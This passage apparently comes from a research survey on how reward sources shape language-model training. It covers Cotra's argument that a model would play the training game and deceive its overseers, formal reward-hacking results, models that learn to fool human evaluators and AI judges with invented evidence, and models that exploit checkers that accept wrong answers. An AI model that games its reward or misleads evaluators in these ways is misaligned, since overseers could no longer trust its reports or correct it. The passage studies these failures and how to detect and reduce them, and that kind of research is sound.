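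Only some of these premises require people to do the scoring. Alex can benefit from flattery, shared prejudices or a pleasing manner only if people score its work. Scoring with a program that compares final answers with stored numbers would remove that incentive on the tasks the program can check. The other premises would still hold. Alex would be a capable planner that understood its training, Magma would be in a hurry, and the score would differ from what Magma wanted. Alex would have reason to look for wrong answers that the program accepts. A sufficiently capable model could also change an automatic reward, because the reward is a number stored on a computer.

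Cotra's argument does not support taking people out of scoring, because she thinks that including human feedback improves on fully automated rewards, though not by enough. She explains in a footnote that she concentrates on human feedback because researchers disagree about its dangers, whereas many already accept that fully automated rewards carry a high risk.

Some people Cotra spoke to thought that training would settle on honesty because it is a simpler or more natural strategy. She finds it risky to assume that training will be powerful enough to produce a model like Alex but miss a strategy that reliably scores higher. Others might hope that Alex would develop a lasting wish to help people early on. Cotra replies that a helpful Alex would also have had to play the training game, so it would behave the same way in the laboratory as a model with quite different goals.

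Byrnes's account of language models gives more reason than she allows to hope that Alex will inherit decency from people. Like those models, Alex begins by learning from human behaviour, and if most of what it does comes from that stage, a later incentive to deceive may change it only slightly. On Byrnes's account, this protection weakens as reinforcement learning contributes more, and he believes that reasoning models already show this effect to a small degree.

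Cotra's argument identifies an incentive and its direction, but she has no way to derive how often training would lead a model to act on it, and she says she is not confident even of the conditional claim. Tests may not help much, because a model that has become safe and a model that has learned what is being tested would both pass.

### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Human judgments and automatic checks are both imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a stand-in at all. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the average it earns under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

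J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the training score and J₂ measures what people really want, the two functions are hackable when switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the training score can never make the result worse.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. That reward is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan, because any plan with a higher score cleans at least as many rooms. But if the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

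Even the safe version fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 and cleans half a room on average. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but cleans one room, so the score favours the robot that cleans less. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may choose at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them values every policy equally.

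This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward function sets the weights. Each reward function therefore ranks policies along one straight direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other.

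Language models choose their words partly at random, so the general rule applies to them. Its practical meaning is limited, though, because two rewards count as hackable if even one switch between policies raises one reward and lowers the other, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is conservative. They also prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards. To indicate how often hacking occurs, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five. The theorem applies equally to a reward model trained on human choices and to a suite of software tests, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

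Agents can exploit flaws in either scoring or task design, the two jobs that people are handing over. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the scoring rule rewards unwanted behaviour from cases in which the rule is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. The usual fix is to change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second, although the cases overlap because the reward and the environment both help define the task.

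### The same checker on easier and harder tasks

Most of the answers an automatic checker rewards can be wrong, even if its error rate is low, when the model is rarely right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right 30 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 300 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so about 4 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 10 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong.

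In general, if the model is right with probability s and the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the wrong share of rewarded answers is

q = f(1 − s) ÷ [s + f(1 − s)].

If the checker accepts 2 percent of wrong answers (f = 2 percent), half of the rewarded answers are wrong once the model's success rate falls to about 2 percent. To keep wrong answers to 5 percent of those rewarded on the harder task, the checker could accept at most about one in every 1,900 wrong answers.

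Training tends to move towards harder tasks as the policy improves, so a checker that did well in trials on easy problems may do much worse later in training, even if nobody has changed it.

The effect on the policy depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random or repeatable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat mistakes as noise, with one rate for accepting wrong answers (ρ₀) and another for rejecting right ones (ρ₁). If the policy is right with probability s, its average reward is then

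ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)s.

For the checker above, this is 0.02 + 0.98s. The policy can raise it only by being right more often, because no kind of wrong answer scores better than any other. Even if 66 percent of rewarded answers are wrong, random errors make learning slower and noisier without pulling the policy towards any particular mistake. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections for this noise improve training.

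Repeatable mistakes are more dangerous. If a test suite never tries an empty input, it will always accept a program that crashes only on empty inputs, and the policy can learn to write such programs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every right answer, and that training raises average reward smoothly, without the sampling noise and finite steps of a real run. Under these assumptions, the acceptance rate never falls, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong (q in the formula above, which they call the hacked share) may rise or fall.

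They divide answers into right ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s_G, s_H or s_N be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that group's answers more likely. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term measures whether learning to give right answers instead of rejected ones also makes the policy more likely to give accepted errors. It may be positive or negative. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors that are already common therefore tend to become more common, because they supply more of the rewarded examples.

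Suppose a toy policy chooses between three answers, one from each group, and has one adjustable number for each answer that sets how likely it is. The condition's first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is above one half. With the checker from the example, the hacked share starts below one half on the easier task and above one half on the harder one. The table shows how it changes on each task during training, under the assumptions of Moya and colleagues.

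| Stage of training | Easier task: right | Easier task: wrong but accepted | Harder task: right | Harder task: wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 1.4% | 1% | 2% |
| Checker accepts 50% of answers | 48% | 1.6% | 7% | 43% |
| Checker accepts 99% of answers | 98.7% | 0.3% | 2% | 97% |

On both tasks, the developer would see the acceptance rate climb to 99 percent, but on the harder one the policy improves for a while and then loses most of that gain. The threshold of one half applies to this toy policy, not to language models in general. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, a policy that began with a hacked share of 30 percent became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while one that began at 10 percent improved throughout the recorded period.

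### What a training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, without other information about which answers are right, a developer cannot catch this problem by studying the record of the run. This holds even if the record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients.

The proof compares two situations with the same prompts, verifier and starting policy. In the first, the verifier accepts only right answers, and in the second, it also accepts some wrong ones. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so any given training record has the same probability in both. If an alarm based on the record went off in 90 percent of runs with accepted errors, it would also go off in 90 percent of runs without them. Even if the developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no procedure that uses only the record can be sure of finding them.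 Such a procedure also cannot be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without reducing right answers too.

These are worst-case results, which allow for every definition of "right" that is consistent with the verifier. A mathematician who reads the answers already knows a good deal about what makes a proof valid, and a second language model may too. That knowledge comes from outside the record, so reading what a model writes can still be useful. But the results rule out using a rising reward curve, or any other statistic computed from the verifier's verdicts, to show that the verifier is sound.

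As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers to find out whether they are really right. Training can then make the errors found in the audits less likely. A crude correction may also make right answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate is growing. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to right answers.

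If the audits cover every accepted error that the policy produces, and the correction stays strong enough, the hacked share at time t obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D ÷ 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the correction strength the developer chooses, κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is, and D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards errors. The first part of the bound shrinks steadily. The second part remains while that pressure lasts, but a stronger correction makes it smaller. If the verifier also rejects some right answers, the guarantee no longer covers overall accuracy, which can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

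They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but wrong earlier digits, so the model could pass the check by copying it. They first trained the model on a set of examples, of which 30 percent were right, 30 percent were wrong but acceptable to the verifier, and 40 percent were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were right. With the correction, 97.2 percent were right when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

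The test confirms that a real language model can behave as the theory predicts under ordinary, imperfect training steps. We can infer little about commercial training from the high failure rate, because the researchers planted the exploit in every prompt and taught the model to use it beforehand. A quarter of the audits may have been enough partly because the exploit was so uniform. Copied hints look much alike, so a few audits are enough to show which behaviour to discourage. A model with many different exploits would probably need more. The audits also contained no mistakes, because the rules determined the right digits. Auditors will accept some wrong answers on work that people find hard to judge.

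## Experiments that change who scores the answers

Researchers train models on the same questions with different rewards to learn how the reward source affects a model. They compare the results against a standard kept out of training, usually an answer key or a full set of unit tests. They use it to measure how often the model is right and, separately, how often the scorer accepts a wrong answer. This second measure, the scorer's false-positive rate, can rise while accuracy stays flat.

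### People as scorers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both numbers with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems that came with 34 unit tests on average. Wen and colleagues first trained each model to imitate worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning with PPO.

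For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts did with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

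Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
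|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Before reinforcement learning, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues used the true standard as the reward, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the earlier results.

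Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and found that the question-answering experiment represented ordinary RLHF poorly. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The training code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, it gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

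Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup that used the general reward model by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer policy (Llama 3.1) and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup. When they cut the passages again in the newer setup, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text alone therefore cannot explain the original decline. The change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered, but they did not separate the effects of the two.

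They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setup, they found a less severe problem: the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because people with little time cannot check long sources either. The measurements of what evaluators accepted remain valid for the models they trained. These results show that a model can learn to persuade people when its scorer cannot check the facts, but they are weak evidence for how often this happens under RLHF when the scorer can.

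Even with the same human judgments, the design of the reward model affects what it rewards. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two types on identical comparisons, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that produces a score. An implicit one takes its score from how much more probable training has made the response:

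score = β ln[ π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x) ],

where π_ref is the model before training and β is a fixed constant. The implicit type relied more on particular words, and it usually ranked responses less accurately once the researchers had paraphrased or translated them. On mathematics and code, which neither type had trained on, it did as well or better. Razin and colleagues measured how accurately the reward models ranked responses, so they did not establish how a policy trained against either type would behave.

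### AI judges in place of people

The first experiments with AI judges tested whether people would like the results as much as those from human judges. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model compare responses for harmlessness but still had people compare them for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback for training a model to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from AI feedback to those from the model before this training 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human feedback. When people compared the AI-feedback and human-feedback summaries directly, they were evenly split.

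These tests showed that an AI judge could match human raters when people evaluated the final model. They could not detect an error that both the AI judge and those people accepted as correct.

In later work, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Rubrics as Rewards*) had a judge score medical answers against criteria written for each question. This worked better than asking for one overall grade, but the evidence came from a benchmark that also uses a judge and a rubric, so the test resembled the training reward.

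*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates why that resemblance matters. Researchers designated one model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it, some that reasoned before scoring and some that did not. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned much higher marks from the gold-standard judge by learning to write adversarial outputs, text that exploits a judge's weaknesses. The same outputs scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that also relies on an AI judge.

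*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used questions with definite answers so that the judge's errors could be counted. The model Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, then judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Training made it more likely to give the answers it accepted and less likely to give those it rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, although people wrote the questions. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct had gone from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

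After training, the judge accepted 91 percent of the policy's wrong answers, up from 65 percent. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because the judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers. The gap is therefore small when the policy is usually right. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy near 20 percent. When the models could reason before answering, accuracy was 76 to 88 percent and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, there was no gap.

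To isolate the judge's effect, Zhou ran a control with the same questions and training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate tracked it, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

Judges that the policy had not trained against also accepted many of the same mistakes. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after the first round of training in one of Zhou's three runs.

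| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Adding judges to a panel helps less than one might expect, because they respond to the same signs of plausibility. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel accepted 73 percent of wrong answers after training, up from 41 percent, and a fourth judge that wasn't used in the reward accepted 85 percent, up from 56 percent.

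Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2 percent, even though it could see the other answer throughout. When it was only told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it accepted 72 percent. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of these problems when allowed to reason, so if it had judged independently, it could have accepted at most 7 percent of wrong answers. The 72 percent rate shows that the answer it was given influenced what it claimed to have worked out.

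In a further experiment, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then rewarded the policy when the two answers matched. This check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The sound reward prevented the inflation but did not make the policy more capable, as its accuracy stayed flat.

Having the judge answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to match. Zhou tested this on programming tasks without training, by selecting the attempt the judge rated highest out of 16. Answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 points, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. Chance also affects whether training produces the inflation. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

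A model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same mathematics problems, rewarding either correct solutions or correct verdicts on the model's own solutions. An answer key determined the reward in both cases. For the smallest model, rewarding correct solutions raised its accuracy at judging another model's work from 45.6 to 46.0 percent, while rewarding correct verdicts raised it to 62.3 percent.

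Training on verdicts also taught the models to solve problems. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 38.4 percent across six tests, compared with 38.9 percent after ordinary training, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A developer who lets a model score its own answers could therefore train its judgment separately, but in this experiment that training still required an answer key.

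### Rewards from agreement and certainty

Some methods dispense with the key and the judge and score a model by how consistent or confident it is. Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the majority-vote method described earlier, test-time reinforcement learning. For K answers a₁ … a_K to one question, the label ŷ and the rewards are:

ŷ = the answer a that maximises Σₖ 1[aₖ = a], with reward r(aₖ) = 1[aₖ = ŷ].

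Zuo and colleagues trained models on each benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

The rule works when the most common answer is right. Suppose six of ten attempts at a problem give the wrong answer, 12, and four give the right answer, 15. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so under GRPO each wrong attempt has an advantage of +0.82 and each right one has −1.22. With an answer key, the right attempts would have had +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. Because only two answers occur, the vote produces exactly the reverse of the correct update. If nothing else changes, 12 will be more common next time and will win the vote by a larger margin.

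*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses evidence from outside tools to correct the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks, for each problem, the share of attempts that give the leading answer and how often that answer has changed recently. Both statistics can be computed without an answer key. They can indicate instability but not which answer is right, because a 60 percent share looks the same whether the leading answer is 12 or 15.

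Voting does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. If three of ten attempts give 12, the other seven all differ, and none is right, the vote wrongly rewards three attempts but correctly gives the other seven nothing. It does more damage when many attempts make the same mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority on a hard problem may reflect a systematic bias, and that voting also discards the other information in the spread of answers.

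Certainty rewards look at the probabilities the policy assigns to each next token. One measure is entropy,

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

which is low when the policy strongly favours one continuation. If two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent, H is 0.69. At 98 and 2 percent, it is 0.10. Entropy minimisation rewards the second case whether or not the favoured token leads to a right answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses a related measure, the average of −ln p over the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it gives 0.69 for the even split and 1.97 for the uneven one, so here a higher number means more certainty. *TTRV* (2025) combines the two ideas for models that also process images, rewarding common answers and low entropy across the set of answers.

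On mathematics, these rewards can work about as well as an answer key, at least at first. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes Intuitor, a method that rewards a model according to how far its next-token probabilities are from uniform. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way on mathematics problems roughly matched the same model trained with GRPO and an answer key, and it did better on programming. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to minimise entropy matched or beat models trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

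The gains may not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer with rewards based on majority voting. Performance first rose about as fast as with correct labels, then collapsed because the model had learned to give the same final answer to every question. Its answers always matched the majority, so it earned the full reward. A 2026 paper by He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with several rewards of this kind.

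The early rise in accuracy is real, but it comes from ability the model already has. If the model answers a question correctly in 60 percent of attempts, training it to agree with itself moves its accuracy towards 100 percent. If it is correct in only 30 percent and gives the same wrong answer in most of the other attempts, the same training moves its accuracy towards zero. A developer who tracks only agreement or certainty will see an increase in both cases.

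### How much error an automatic check can contain

Rejecting right answers (false negatives) and accepting wrong ones (false positives) do different kinds of damage. Suppose a checker rejects one right answer in five at random and never accepts a wrong one. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0, so the policy still scores highest by being right. If the checker instead rejects every answer written as a fraction, the policy can learn to write decimals, and right answers still score highest unless the checker rejects every form of the right answer.

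When a verifier gives false positives, a wrong answer can receive as much reward as a right one, so if a policy finds a mistake that the verifier reliably accepts, correcting it would not increase its reward. This matters most on hard tasks, as the theory of verifier error predicts.

Experiments with faulty verdicts are consistent with this. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that training tolerates moderate verifier noise, and Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic false positives do more harm than false negatives. A developer therefore needs to know what kinds of errors a verifier makes as well as how often it makes them.

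Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested whether human work could make up for what a checker misses. They trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell human solutions from the policy's, and multiplied the two rewards:

reward = (1 if the checker accepts, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it).

Answers that fail the check earn nothing however human they look. Among those that pass, the more human-looking ones earn more.

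On an arithmetic task with a deliberately flawed checker, a policy trained with the checker alone exploited the flaw until it no longer did the task. With the discriminator added, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. The discriminator could presumably detect the exploit because it looked unlike anything in the human examples. An exploit that resembled ordinary human work would be harder to catch.

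The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to repair faulty Python programs under three rewards. With the unit tests alone, it became more accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction to keep its changes small. With the discriminator alone, it made small, human-looking edits but did not become more accurate. With both, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent and the edits stayed close in size to those people make. Nobody scored individual attempts in any of these runs. People instead supplied about 22,000 example repairs, which determined what the discriminator classified as human. Those examples allowed the reward to reflect how closely an edit resembled a person's, which the tests did not measure.

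### Why an improvement does not validate the reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. One assigned 1 or 0 at random. Another rewarded only answers that matched a label known to be wrong, and a third rewarded any answer placed inside the required marker. The table gives the gain on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

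| Reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format | 13.8 |

A random reward cannot favour right answers, so the improvement must have come from something else. This model often writes Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and is more accurate when it does. Training raised the share of such answers from 65 percent to over 90 percent, even with uninformative rewards. The same rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which lack this useful pattern.

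Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to the optimiser's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent would have to pass 100 percent to reach its limit, so the limit never restricts its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cancels more of the upward pushes on rare tokens. Over many updates, the policy becomes more likely to produce the tokens it already produced most often. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

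In this experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and rewarding agreement with the majority vote raised it by 5.7 points more. Without the random-reward control, a study would have credited voting with the full 27.1-point gain, most of which did not depend on it. Many of the encouraging results for rewards based on certainty or voting come from Qwen models, so those experiments need a random-reward control and a second model family before anyone can say how much the reward contributed.

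### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

Results like these raise a doubt about RLVR with correct answers too. Training may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, an effect that researchers call sharpening. They test for it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

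Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, but the trained one could solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than the same models without it when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many. The researchers concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach,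 and that it narrows the range of problems they can solve.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) answered that most such training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics problems where the original was already strong, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared as the number of attempts grew.

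These results are compatible, because the answer may depend on the task and the length of training. The measure also has limits. A numerical answer can be right by luck after hundreds of attempts, which makes the untrained model look more capable than it is. A model that fails every sampled attempt may still have some chance of succeeding, and raising that chance from one in a million to one in two would be an enormous practical change, even if it counted as sharpening under the textbook definition.

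The dispute over whether RLVR mostly sharpens a model's existing abilities affects how much the model could learn without an answer key. If RLVR mostly does this, a majority vote among the model's answers can replace the key with little loss wherever the model is already usually right. But to learn something it almost never gets right, the model needs a reward that can pick out the rare correct answer. Rewards based on the model's certainty or the agreement among its answers will instead favour its usual wrong answers.

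### Limits of small models and checkable tasks

Nearly all of these experiments use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and model size can reverse a result. Answering first made Zhou's smallest programming judge less reliable but made the larger ones more reliable. A developer with a much larger model therefore cannot assume that an effect will even go in the same direction.

The training runs are also short. Zhou's main result comes from two rounds of at most 96 optimiser steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Under majority voting, a run looks successful early on but looks like a failure if training continues, so a short experiment can miss a collapse or a late recovery.

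Most of these experiments use mathematics and code because researchers need to know which answers are right before they can count a scorer's errors. For a business plan or a research proposal, there may be no answer key to show when a judge has been fooled. Wen and colleagues' study is the only one here that measured how training changed people's ability to spot errors, and it involved 45 people who had minutes for each verdict. Specialists with a week might do much better on the same outputs, or they might face errors that are as hard for them to spot as these were for the students.

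Comparing finished models cannot replace these experiments, because the models differ in more than their rewards. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their chat-trained models beat several mathematics-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on conversation and creative writing, but the two groups had trained on different tasks as well as different rewards. Commercial developers also combine several reward sources in one training run, and experiments that change one source at a time cannot show whether a checker will limit the effect of a judge's flaws or whether the policy will learn to satisfy both.

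## Experiments in which models make their own tasks and environments

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people wrote the questions, even when a model marked the answers. As a model improves, it learns less from a fixed set of questions. Researchers have therefore trained models to write new tasks, and some now use models to build whole environments for agents to practise in. A model that learns to write tasks needs its own reward, and the two simplest rewards both fail.

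### Rewarding a good task

Some reward rules let a task generator score every time with tasks that teach the solver nothing. If the generator earns a point whenever the solver fails, it can set impossible tasks, such as a maze with a wall around the goal. If it earns a point whenever the solver succeeds, it can set trivial ones, such as an empty room with the goal beside the starting position.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a reward that avoids both problems. In their method, PAIRED, developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. One model, the adversary, chooses those settings. Two agents then attempt the maze: the protagonist, which the developers want to train, and an antagonist, which is on the adversary's side. The adversary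 earns

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the total reward that an agent collects in that maze. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. If the antagonist reaches it in 90 percent of attempts and the protagonist in 20 percent, regret is 0.7. In a maze with no way through, both agents score 0, so regret is 0. In an empty room both score 1, and regret is again 0. As the protagonist learns to solve simple mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones. Agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random layouts or on layouts chosen to make them fail.

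Regret compares an agent with the best possible agent, which nobody has for most interesting tasks, so PAIRED uses the antagonist as a substitute. Several later methods instead estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of how much reward it will collect. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two such estimates on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot. Neither reliably identified the layouts that the robot solved only some of the time. Both gave high scores to layouts it had already mastered, so it spent much of its training on layouts that taught it little. True regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, which suggests that regret is a sound way to choose layouts and that the estimates were inaccurate.

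Rutherford and colleagues used a simpler score, which they call learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p),

where p is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. One success in eight attempts gives 0.11, four give 0.25, and eight give 0. The first factor, p, is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Learnability is also the square of the standard deviation that, as Bay and Yearick proved, sets the strength of a GRPO update. A generator that maximises it therefore sets the tasks from which the optimiser can learn most at that moment. By default, the method tries 5,000 random layouts, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from them. It outperformed the established methods in all four test settings.

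Learnability needs only one agent, but it gives less information than regret. If all eight attempts fail, learnability is 0, whether the task is impossible or just too hard for now. Regret can separate these cases if the antagonist succeeds. Learnability also doesn't distinguish difficulty from luck. If the task is to guess a coin toss, the success rate p stays at 0.5 and learnability stays at its maximum, although there is nothing to learn. True regret would be 0, because the best possible agent also guesses right half the time.

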